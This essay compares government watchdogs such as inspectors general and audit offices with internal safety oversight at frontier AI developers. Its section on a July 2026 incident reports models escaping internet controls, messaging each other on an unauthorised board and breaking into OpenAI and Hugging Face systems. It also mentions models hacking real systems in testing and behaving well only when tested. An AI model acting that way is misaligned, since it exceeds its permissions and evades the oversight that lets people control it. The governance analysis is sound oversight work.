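# Government watchdog design as a model for internal safety oversight at AI developers

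## Government watchdogs and the oversight AI developers have now

A government watchdog examines a public organisation and reports on it without running it. Most democracies have several and give them legal rights that ordinary advisers lack, such as the right to see records or to report without going through the head of the organisation. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, have recently set up safety teams, advisory groups and, in a few cases, board safety committees that do some of the same work. These bodies are new and mostly voluntary, while government watchdogs have decades of practice, so it makes sense to ask which of the watchdogs' rules would work inside a company. Some probably would, but others depend on things a company doesn't have, such as a legislature.

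### Inspectors general, audit offices and ombudsmen

An inspector general works inside the agency he or she examines. The US federal government has 70 whose posts exist by statute, by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a primer for members of Congress. These statutory inspectors general report both to the head of the agency and to Congress. (The armed services also have inspectors general who work for a commander, which is a different arrangement.)

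The design dates from the 1970s. Congressional investigators had found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and weaknesses in its audit and investigation units. A House committee recommended putting those units under a single official who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programmes. Congress created the post in 1976, and two years later the Inspector General Act set up twelve inspectors general on similar lines. The Senate committee behind the act reasoned that auditors have an inherent conflict of interest when they work for the person whose programmes they are auditing.

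The primer gives the example of the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose inspector general has examined waiting times for medical care through an audit across a regional network of hospitals, an inspection of a single facility, and an investigation of employees alleged to have manipulated the figures to meet scheduling goals. Suppose a clerk tells the inspector general's office that colleagues are falsifying the waiting list. The office must protect the clerk's identity. It can open an investigation on its own initiative, and the head of the agency can't forbid it, except in some national security matters. Investigators can go straight to the scheduling records and question people under oath. Anyone they catch may face discipline or prosecution.

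If a problem seems to involve more than a few employees, auditors examine the whole programme and write recommendations. They send the final report to the head of the agency and must post it on the inspector general's website within three days. The agency then decides what to do, because an inspector general can't order it to act. But twice a year the inspector general reports on the recommendations the agency hasn't carried out, and the agency head must send that report to Congress unaltered, though he or she may add comments. The inspector general reports "particularly serious or flagrant problems" to the agency head immediately in a seven-day letter, which the agency head must send to Congress within seven days.

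An audit office, by contrast, stands outside every department. It is a national body, usually tied to the legislature, that audits government spending and performance. The American one is the Government Accountability Office, which also writes the standards that inspectors general must follow in their audits. In Britain it is the National Audit Office, which typically starts a case from a work plan rather than a complaint. The office picks a subject, such as a computer system running late and over budget. Its auditors collect papers and interview officials, then show the department a draft so that it can dispute the facts. After publication, a committee of the House of Commons publicly questions the department's most senior civil servant about the findings. The committee makes its own recommendations, and the government replies to them in writing.

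An ombudsman investigates complaints from members of the public against public bodies. Most ombudsmen cannot make binding decisions, so they rely on recommendations and publicity. A British case shows the limits of this approach. Women whose state pension age had risen complained that the Department for Work and Pensions had told them too late. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman found that the department had been too slow in writing to them, and in March 2024 it recommended compensation. The ombudsman put the report before Parliament because it doubted that the department would pay. In December 2024 ministers apologised for the delay but declined to pay.

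Consultants can also investigate a department and write a critical report, but a statutory inspector general has six additional features. First, inspectors general have direct access to the agency's records. Second, they must report both to the head of the organisation and to a second body outside the head's control. Third, rules govern their appointment and dismissal. The President chooses half of the 70, with the Senate's consent, and for most of the 70, whoever wants to remove one must give Congress written reasons thirty days ahead. Fourth, most of their audit and inspection reports are published on a public website. Fifth, employees can complain to them in confidence. Sixth, they run no programmes, so they never have to judge their own decisions.

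Each of these features is weaker in places than it sounds. Agency heads appoint the other half of the inspectors general, so 35 of them owe their jobs to the head of the organisation they examine. Thirty days' notice delays a dismissal but doesn't prevent it. Still, each feature is a rule, and someone outside the agency can check whether it is followed.

### The bodies inside a developer

No frontier developer has an inspector general in this sense. Each has bodies that do parts of the job, and the fullest public description of them is usually the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve of these documents in detail and is the source for much of what follows about named companies.

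The safety team does the hands-on work of testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and working on the safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal deployment (employees using it for practical work), and another before release to outsiders.

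A company can reorganise such a team whenever it likes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders have little evidence to judge who is right. By contrast, when the Trump administration moved the management of the US Agency for International Development's funds to the State Department, the agency's statutory office of inspector general kept operating, and it still oversees that money.

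Some developers put an advisory group between the safety team and the executives. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and the plans for safeguards, judges how much risk remains and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic gave much of this work to one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions and oversees how the company carries out the policy.

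A board safety committee is a group of directors who sit above the executives and oversee the company's safety and security decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from management and reverse a decision. In November 2026 OpenAI still described both this committee and its advisory group as part of the process, but said only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

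Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes the technical sense of "internal audit" from the loose one, which covers any audit that insiders carry out. In corporate governance, the term refers to a specific team that checks whether the company's risk management and controls work. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, typically to its audit committee.

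The usual way to organize these roles is the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the line managers who make the product and deal with customers, and they carry ultimate responsibility for the risk. The second line is risk functions, such as compliance or security staff, who support those managers and are also supposed to monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in core operations and gives the board an independent view of how well managers and risk staff are doing. Most listed companies use some version of this model, and it is especially popular in finance.

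Schuett argues that a company with risk staff still benefits from a third line, internal audit, because of how boards get their information. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives choose to tell them, which may be what the executives think the directors want to hear. The law holds the board responsible for overseeing risk, yet the people it oversees know far more than it does. The head of internal audit can tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's figures on the size of a risk.

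Internal audit is the closest thing an ordinary company has to an inspector general. It stays out of operations and can report to the board without going through the chief executive. But the board is part of the same company, and the company doesn't have to show the report to anyone outside.

AI developers fit the model awkwardly. Safety researchers help build the safeguards they then assess, so they are partly first line and partly second. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments and also oversees compliance with the rules for approving them. An inspector general with both duties would be auditing his or her own approvals. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell from the framework which line the post belonged to.

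### What twelve safety frameworks contain

Using public information up to 2024, Schuett found that frontier developers did not seem to have set up a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function. In a December 2025 paper, since revised, Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored each of the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

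A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning it didn't mention the matter and 50% meaning it gave decent information with important gaps. Hedged wording lowered the score, so "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring on the governance criteria and a colleague did it on the rest. Two more people then reviewed every score for consistency.

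The scores were low. Anthropic came top with 34% overall and OpenAI had 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. The median for governance was 20%, while an imaginary company that copied the best provision from each of the twelve would have scored 75%, the widest such gap in any group. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that this is because methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet, whereas banks have long had board committees and internal auditors, which AI companies could adopt now.

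Four of the governance criteria come closest to what a watchdog does:

| Criterion | Highest score | Partial credit | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic, 25% | nine companies at 10% or below |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | G42 and Anthropic, 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI, 10% | seven companies at 0% |
| Independent challenge to management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Anthropic and Meta, 25% | seven companies at 10% or below |
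| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Microsoft, G42 and Cohere, 25% | eight companies at 0% |

(Naver is a South Korean internet company and G42 an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI helped G42 to write its framework, as the researchers disclose, so its scores deserve a little extra caution.)

OpenAI's results are unusual because it has the joint highest score for a board committee with power to overturn executives' decisions, but 0% for internal audit. On paper, its directors can reverse a decision but have no independent team of their own to warn them when they need to. Schuett describes this same gap in a board's information.

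The frameworks do much better on decision-making, with most of the twelve scoring 50% or more for setting out how the company makes a go or no-go decision on a model. Executives nearly always make that decision, though. OpenAI's framework leaves all final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and Anthropic's left the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The frameworks score higher on outside review than on internal audit, with G42 at 90% and Anthropic at 75%, but Anthropic limited its roughly annual review to whether the company had followed its procedures. All twelve scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators write up their findings independently and without suppression, a commitment any audit office would regard as basic.

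These scores are based on companies' documents, so they show whether a process exists on paper but not whether it is any good. A company with good internal auditors and a terse framework would score badly, while a company could score well on promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation its framework had led people to expect. A zero for internal audit is therefore only weak evidence that a company has no internal auditors, though it is strong evidence that the company hasn't promised anyone outside that it will keep them.

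Companies have also revised these documents. xAI and Google DeepMind both issued new versions during the assessment and lost points for the changes. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's earlier version named three internal councils that oversaw the framework, but the newer one refers only to an "appropriate governance function". In February 2026, too late to be scored, Anthropic published a third version of its policy, which removed its promise to pause development unilaterally and came with a long public explanation. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too. The two highest scores in the assessment therefore apply to a policy that Anthropic has replaced and a framework that OpenAI set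 out to rewrite.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 pushed OpenAI to change its safety practices. The company was testing internally how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it on 21 July.

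For oversight, the weeks before the break-in matter more than the break-in itself, because people inside OpenAI had seen the problem but what they had seen did not reach the people who could have acted on it. In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. By OpenAI's own account, the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can halt a run.

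An inspector general might not have caught this, because government audits tend to take months and only about six weeks passed between the first sighting and the break-in. The review that followed is a better comparison. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and on the same day two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI calls their investigation independent, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI requested the analysis and asked for it to cover only 7 to 13 July. A statutory inspector general would have chosen the period to review, and the one OpenAI chose leaves out the sightings in May and the alert in June.

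In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had also hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing, Axios reported. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents. The industry has responded partly by letting outsiders in. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors who will have access to its internal systems, and linked the step to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government.

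People who agree that the existing arrangements fell short hold three main views about how to fix them. Some think developers should give safety staff and internal auditors rights and job security like those of an inspector general. Others would keep safety staff under the chief executive, where they are close to decisions and the person who makes those decisions is also accountable for them. A third group thinks no one on the company's payroll can be independent enough, so outside auditors and evaluators should do the checking.

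## The case for protected watchdogs inside the company

The case for protecting insiders starts with the fact that a board can overrule a chief executive only if it knows there is something to overrule. Suppose that a week before a planned release, a tester finds that the new model can probably break into well-defended computer networks. The tester tells a manager, who tells an advisory group, which advises the chief executive, who briefs the board. The tester, the manager and the advisory group all work for the chief executive, who may badly want to release the model. The warning can get lost even if nobody lies. One person calls the result borderline, the next leaves it out of a summary, and the directors approve a release that they might have stopped.

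Supporters of protected internal watchdogs would keep safety testers inside the company, because insiders see a model long before release and know which colleagues to ask about it. They would change who can appoint, dismiss and pay the testers, and would let the testers reach the board without going through the chief executive.

### Caputo's proposal

Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, worked out what this would mean for OpenAI in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). He argues that a company needs both a board or similar body at the top that can override the chief executive and, below it, safety staff whom the chief executive doesn't directly control.

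Caputo traced the route a warning would take at OpenAI under its rules at the time. The Preparedness Team reported to the Safety Advisory Group, with a fast track to the group's chair for urgent findings. The group decided whether to send the case to the company's leaders and the board. The leaders chose what to do, and the board could veto their choice.

The board formally had the final say, but the chief executive appointed the group's members and chair after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, which left members little time to gain experience, and the framework protected no one in either body from removal. If the team saw a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore depended on bodies the chief executive controlled for the information it needed to oversee the chief executive.

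Caputo models his remedy on independent agencies, US government bodies that Congress has partly shielded from the President. His main example is the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the President can remove them only for cause. The Federal Reserve also funds itself with interest from the securities it owns, so it doesn't need funding from Congress. A president who wants a boom before an election can't easily get one by threatening the governors' jobs or budget.

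Caputo would change three things at OpenAI. Members of the Preparedness Team and the Safety Advisory Group would be protected against removal. The board would have to ratify their appointments, instead of only being consulted. And the company would set aside a fund that didn't depend on its growth, so that staff could oppose a launch without risking their livelihoods. Both bodies would get their authority from the board, which would check that they did their work well. Caputo doesn't say what would count as a good reason for removal, how big the fund should be, or who should hold it.

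He concedes that this would slow decisions and divert resources from delivering the benefits of AI. He also concedes that US courts have turned against independent agencies for similar reasons, at least since *Seila Law v. CFPB*, a 2020 Supreme Court case about the head of a consumer finance agency. But he thinks the argument for independence is stronger in a company than in government. A president is supposed to serve the public, so shielding an agency from the president takes power from someone who has the right goal. An AI company also pursues profit, which can compete with the public's interest, and protecting its safety staff helps protect that interest.

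Unlike Federal Reserve governors, who set interest rates, inspectors general only examine other people's decisions. A president can also dismiss inspectors general more easily, but they have access to records and publish most of their reports, neither of which Caputo's proposal includes.

A safety team has its own testing work to protect, so the independent agency is probably the better model for it. The inspector general is a better model for someone who checks whether that team's tests are any good.

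### OpenAI's rules after Caputo

About six months after Caputo's article, the company issued a second version of its framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). On most of the points he raised, it is no closer to what he wanted:

| | First version, as Caputo read it | His proposal | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the advisory group | Chief executive, after consulting the board | Board ratifies | Chief executive or a delegate; no role for the board |
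| Length of service | One year, rotating | Not specified | One year, renewable by the chief executive or delegate |
| Removal | No protection | Protection | No protection |
| Money | No separate fund | Separate fund | Chief executive or delegate provides resources |

Renewable terms partly answer Caputo's worry about lost experience, but they also make it easy for the chief executive to drop an awkward member by waiting for the year to end. Protecting seats on the group might not achieve much anyway. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the members as internal safety leaders, so they presumably have other jobs at OpenAI that the chief executive could still take away.

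The group also can't delay decisions, because OpenAI gives it no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision and its Safety and Security Committee can review one, but the committee gets its reports and information from the leadership. The framework doesn't set out a way for the advisory group to report directly to the board. This is the problem Caputo described, and the 2025 wording makes it a little worse.

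The new version helps in other respects. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. An employee who suspects that the group played down a result therefore has something to check that suspicion against.

The 2025 framework doesn't assign the testing to the Preparedness Team by name. In December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the technical work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Eight months later the company denied press reports that it had disbanded the team. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to ask the board before reorganising the team. The company has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so these rules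 may change again.

### What internal auditors would do

Even a well-protected safety team can run bad tests. Schuett's proposal deals with this by giving the board its own internal audit team, separate from the people who manage the risk.

Schuett gives several examples of what such a team could catch. A developer may never have tested for some dangerous capability, so auditors would review how it chose its tests. Laboratory results may not reliably predict how the model behaves in public. The people who test a model during training are often the people who built it, and they have reasons to want it released. Auditors could join their discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. A capable model might also behave well only during tests, and auditors with enough technical skill could look for signs of that themselves.

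The same reasoning applies to a company's promises. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if safeguards fell short of what a model's capabilities required. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. By attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents, auditors could tell the board whether staff had properly assessed the safeguards. Schuett also proposes letting employees take concerns to the auditors.

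Schuett cites studies of ordinary companies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies are some evidence for internal watchdogs, but they don't establish that such watchdogs would work at AI developers, partly because well-run firms may be more likely to have good auditors. Nobody had studied the effect at a frontier developer, since none seemed to have an internal audit team.

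Schuett concedes three limits, and one of them is friction. Executives and researchers may find auditors annoying and resist them if they fear exposure. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks it plausible that auditors would have found flaws in some of its methods. Fixing them could have added weeks or months. He argues that such delays can also benefit the company, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is a bit weak, because a company can avoid embarrassing demonstrations without an audit team.

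Another limit is capture. Auditors may be independent of management on paper, but executives often find informal ways to influence them, and Schuett calls this an ongoing challenge for every internal audit team. This is a serious problem for the idea of protected insiders. Rules on appointment, dismissal and money can stop a chief executive from threatening an auditor, but they do much less to stop an auditor from softening a finding, without being asked, because she likes her colleagues or hopes for a job in management. Schuett's answer is to use outside auditors and testers as well.

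The third is skill. Few people know both AI and internal auditing, so Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. The auditors would also have to develop their methods as they went, because there is no established way to audit a frontier developer.

### Four choices in setting up an audit team

Schuett left open how a developer would set up such a team. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, identify four choices: what to audit, who does it, how often, and what the auditors may see.

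Auditors can examine the model itself, for example by checking whether its safeguards block harmful requests. They can also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response, or the company's governance, meaning who makes decisions and whether warnings reach the people who need them. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, are the most likely to delay a release, and go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around safeguards.

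Governance audits are cheap and stay valid for longer, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented procedures for handling risks and incidents but left known security flaws unpatched. Attackers exploited those flaws in 2017. Audits of the surrounding systems fall somewhere in between. They can use established methods from computer security, but they can't show how dangerous the model itself is.

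In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's weak points were mostly in systems and governance, so an audit of the model alone would probably have missed them.

Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. The head of audit knows the company and can restrict what the specialists see.

Auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year, which is slow for this industry. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, so three releases could pass between audits. Quarterly audits would be more current but would take up a lot of the safety team's time, so the researchers suggest saving them for the riskiest areas or the period after a serious incident. Auditors can also do a rapid review of an unexpected problem in six to eight weeks. Even that would probably have been too slow to prevent the Hugging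 Face break-in, which came about six weeks after the first warning sign. Continuous auditing, in which software checks controls all the time, might have been fast enough, but it is the least mature option and the software itself has to be audited.

Auditors who see just policies and organisation charts can report only what the company intends. With internal procedures, they can judge whether its controls are well designed, but they need interviews and incident records to find out whether people follow them. To check how a model or a security system behaves, they need technical material such as logs and test results, and sometimes access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. More useful material could also do more damage if it leaked, and the theft of a model's weights could be catastrophic.

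Gomez and colleagues suggest compromises such as secure rooms and time-limited access. This favours insiders, who already work within the company's security. If a company still refuses access, auditors should say openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

### The European commitment

Many frontier developers have already accepted a similar commitment by signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code's eighth commitment requires a company to decide and document who is responsible for assessing whether it adequately manages systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose how to organise the work, so it can use an internal audit team but doesn't have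 to.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Legal and compliance reviews check that staff follow the framework, but the document names no internal audit team. The company assesses the framework at least once a year, and material changes go to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

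A parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors, so the Irish board seems unlikely to stand up to OpenAI's chief executive on its own. The Foundation's committee is better placed to do that, but the framework only includes a promise to show it material changes, not a regular independent assessment of whether the safeguards work.

### When the board is weak

A protected watchdog is most useful to a board that wants to act but lacks the facts. OpenAI has brought in people who could use such facts well. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI named Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair of the Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation has also added Paul Christiano to its board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. Directors like these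 can probably tell a good risk assessment from a bad one, but they still need someone to give them the assessments.

It's harder to see what a watchdog can do for a board that knows about a danger and won't or can't act. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School has looked at OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, two unusual structures meant to restrain the chief executive and the pursuit of profit. The trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. Tallarita doubts that either structure will control the profit motive. According to Caputo, he argues that any internal team will be overpowered unless the company's basic structure includes a counterweight to the chief executive.

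Caputo thinks events at OpenAI have proved Tallarita right. Most of the directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 lost their seats when he returned days later. By October 2024, almost half of the company's AI safety researchers had left. The researchers' departures don't show that Caputo's protections would have helped, though, because a rule against dismissal can't stop people from resigning.

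In response to Tallarita, he argues that a company needs both a strong board or trust at the top and protected staff underneath, because oversight by the board alone has also proved ineffective. He admits that even this might not be enough.

This answers only part of the objection. Under Caputo's scheme the board ratifies appointments and backs the safety staff, so a weak board leaves them poorly protected. If a chief executive dismisses the head of safety and the directors don't object, nobody else in the company can reverse the decision. Federal Reserve governors have stronger protection because it is set by statute, which a president can't repeal alone. The separate fund might hold up better than the other two protections, but only if someone outside the company controlled it.

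A watchdog could still do some good under a weak board. Directors who have received a written warning can't later claim that nobody told them, which may make a cautious director less willing to approve a release without scrutiny. The warning will worry them less if they expect it to stay inside the company.

Caputo and Schuett both think voluntary measures won't be enough. Caputo wants outside regulation even if companies adopt his protections, and Schuett suggests that the law may eventually have to require internal audit, as it already does in some other industries. Under such a law, a company couldn't abolish its audit team after an unwelcome report, though the law would also have to protect the individual auditors.

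## The case for safety staff who answer to the chief executive

Some people think that separating safety staff from the rest of the company does more harm than good, because making auditors hard to dismiss doesn't make engineers willing to talk to them. They would instead place a safety expert close to the chief executive, who decides whether to release a model and takes much of the blame if it goes wrong. As a trusted adviser, the expert would hear about problems early and could raise them with the chief executive the same day.

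### Ball's argument against separate teams

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, makes part of this case in *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, a May 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He argues that a separate safety team acts as a kind of internal regulator and easily ends up in an "us vs. them" relationship with everyone else. Product engineers stop working with it, and managers who want results learn to discount its warnings, including the legitimate ones. Ball quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who has criticised safety bureaucracies for turning safety from an ethical responsibility of the people doing the work into something they must account for to people who don't do it. Engineers can then start to treat safety as someone else's job.

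A separate team can also become short-sighted. Ball cites the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, where he thinks safety staff focused on regulatory compliance and employees' conduct and missed larger risks. He adds that both accidents had complex causes. At an AI company, it is often hard to say what counts as safety work. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, as a safety technique, but it also turned out to be the key to making ChatGPT a useful product.

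Ball would spread safety work across all the teams that build the models, though he calls some central oversight essential. He doesn't argue that safety staff should report to the chief executive, but his proposal would probably have that result. A safety engineer on a product team answers to a product manager, who answers to the chief executive, and the engineer has no other reporting line unless the company adds one.

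Commenters on Hyperdimensional objected to Ball's use of the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters. Ball cites them because managers ignored safety staff who had raised the problems that destroyed both shuttles. One commenter answered that this shows the danger of ignoring a safety team, not that an organisation is safer without one. Another pointed out that a company can make every team responsible for safety and still keep a dedicated group to look for dangers the others miss. Ball replied that he had nothing against employing safety staff and wanted safety built into every function.

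Both objections seem right. A safety engineer inside a product team still faces the same impatient manager and has fewer colleagues to back her up.

### How a military inspector general works

The US Army has a much older system of oversight by staff who answer to the person in charge. The Army has more than 1,500 inspectors general, according to the U.S. Army's *Trio crowned Inspectors General of the Year*. They have little in common with the statutory inspectors general of civilian departments except the name.

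The post of inspector general dates from the War of Independence. Friedrich von Steuben, who had been drilling George Washington's troops at Valley Forge, took the post in May 1778. Congress required him to report "all abuses, neglect and deficiencies" to the Commander in Chief, and many regimental colonels bitterly resented this. The U.S. Army credits his character and tact with overcoming much of their resistance. His training probably helped too, because it made their regiments better at fighting.

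The U.S. Army's current *Inspector General Activities and Procedures* (2020) places an inspector general on the commander's personal staff. The inspector general must be the commander's confidant, someone with whom the commander can discuss any aspect of the command "with complete trust". The commander also writes the inspector general's performance rating. But commanders can't freely choose their uniformed inspectors general, because the Army's most senior inspector general, titled The Inspector General, selects them from nominees.

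Suppose a commander wants to know whether a division is ready to deploy. The commander signs an order for an inspection, and the inspector general's staff visit the units, look for the causes of any problems and recommend solutions. They are entitled to the records they need, with exceptions such as legally privileged material. But they can't inspect or investigate anything without the commander's written permission.

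Army inspectors general need no permission to train people, conduct limited inquiries or help soldiers with complaints. Any soldier, family member or civilian employee can come to them. The Army recommends putting the office somewhere busy and away from headquarters, so that visitors don't stand out. Since the 2020 revision of the regulation, inspectors general have had to forward allegations to commanders to resolve, according to the U.S. Army's *Inspector General releases updated regulation and guides*.

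The stated purpose of the U.S. Congress' *Inspector General Act of 1978*, by contrast, was to create "independent and objective units" in civilian departments. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Offices of Inspector General* explains that the agency head normally has only "general supervision" over the inspector general.

| | Army inspector general | Statutory inspector general |
|---|---|---|
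| Works for | The commander | The agency head and Congress, through dual reporting |
| Who can start an investigation | The commander, or The Inspector General | The inspector general |
| Who sees the reports | The commander; outsiders only with permission | The agency head, Congress and usually the public |
| Allegation against the person in charge | Goes up to The Inspector General | The inspector general can investigate it |

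Safety staff who answer to a chief executive are in roughly the same position as an Army inspector general, though they usually have weaker rights to see records.

### Candour and speed

The military model is fast. Army inspectors general walk around the command and tell the commander what they notice, often in person, because a written report would arrive too late to be useful. A chief executive deciding whether to continue a training run would benefit from having someone in that role.

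Defenders of the model also say that it produces more honest information. *Statement of Elmer B. Staats, Comptroller General* (1978) quotes a letter in which the acting Under Secretary of the Air Force made this argument. Staats headed the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), whose staff had asked to see Air Force inspection reports. The Air Force refused, arguing that inspectors criticise more freely and interviewees speak more candidly when reports stay confidential, and that releasing the reports would break faith with the interviewees.

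Employees at an AI developer may speak more openly to safety staff who answer to the chief executive. An engineer might admit to the chief executive's trusted adviser that her team rushed a test, but give a carefully prepared answer to an auditor whose report could reach a regulator.

Staats told a Senate subcommittee that under the policy, his auditors received "statements of fact" instead of the reports. The inspectors' staff had removed all opinions, conclusions, recommendations and supporting documents from these statements. GAO couldn't tell whether the facts were complete or whether managers had fixed anything. The Air Force had also frequently replaced audits with inspections, so serious problems that inspectors found didn't reach Congress and may not have reached the Defense Department either.

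The candour argument is very hard to test because outsiders can't see the reports that would support it. Staats also argued that secrecy and publication weren't the only options. His office handled classified military data and personal tax returns every day without disclosing them. A board's auditor could likewise read a safety adviser's reports without publishing them, although some engineers would still say less if they knew the board might read them.

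Some evidence also suggests that an independent watchdog can earn managers' trust. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Defense Department's statutory watchdog, told Congress in 1998 that it had joined more than 100 of the department's management teams and working groups in the previous five years, which it took as a sign of good working relationships. That is the office's own account, and such closeness can create a conflict of interest, because an inspector general who helps redesign a process may later have to audit it. Most Army inspectors general avoid this problem by commenting on draft policies without saying whether they agree with them.

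### Why the Defense Department has both kinds

The 1978 act covered mostly civilian agencies and left out the Defense Department. Each of the three military departments already had its own inspector general, but Staats didn't think these officers met the standards of independence that GAO required of auditors. He advised Congress to keep the services' auditors separate from them, partly because he feared that GAO would otherwise lose access to audit reports too. He also thought a new office for the rest of the department was desirable if a civilian headed it.

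GAO had supported statutory inspectors general in other departments partly because both the agency head and Congress would then hear about fraud and waste. It repeated this reasoning in 1980, when a bill would have created one at Defense. By the time GAO published *Who Is Watching the Defense Dollars?* (1982), Congress was considering a bill to merge some of the department's audit, inspection and investigation units and give them more independence and authority.

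Congress created the office later that year, despite a lot of resistance inside the department. It let the Secretary of Defense prohibit an audit or investigation where this was necessary to protect national security interests. Under the version of the law in the U.S. Code's *5 USC Appendix 8*, the inspector general must tell congressional committees of any such prohibition within thirty days, and the Secretary then has thirty days to send them the reasons. By 1998 no Secretary had used the power. But according to a ten-year review by the U.S. House of Representatives, the department sought control in other ways, such as trying to make the inspector general clear investigative activities with management.

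The military services kept their own inspectors general, so commanders still have confidants, and Congress has a watchdog that commanders don't control. An AI developer could copy the rule on stopping an investigation fairly easily. For example, the chief executive could halt an audit that risked exposing a model's weights, as long as the chief executive had to explain the decision in writing and the auditor had to report it to the board.

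### When the person in charge is the problem

The Army expects its inspectors general to be independent enough that soldiers will come to them even when "the commander may be part of the problem". It relies on rules as well as character to achieve this. An inspector general who receives an allegation against a general must normally pass it to The Inspector General within two working days, and commanders may not look into such allegations themselves. A commander who removes an inspector general for cause must report it to The Inspector General immediately, but doesn't need anyone's agreement first.

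These rules work because almost every commander has a superior. They are less useful at the top, where The Inspector General is the confidential adviser to the Secretary of the Army.

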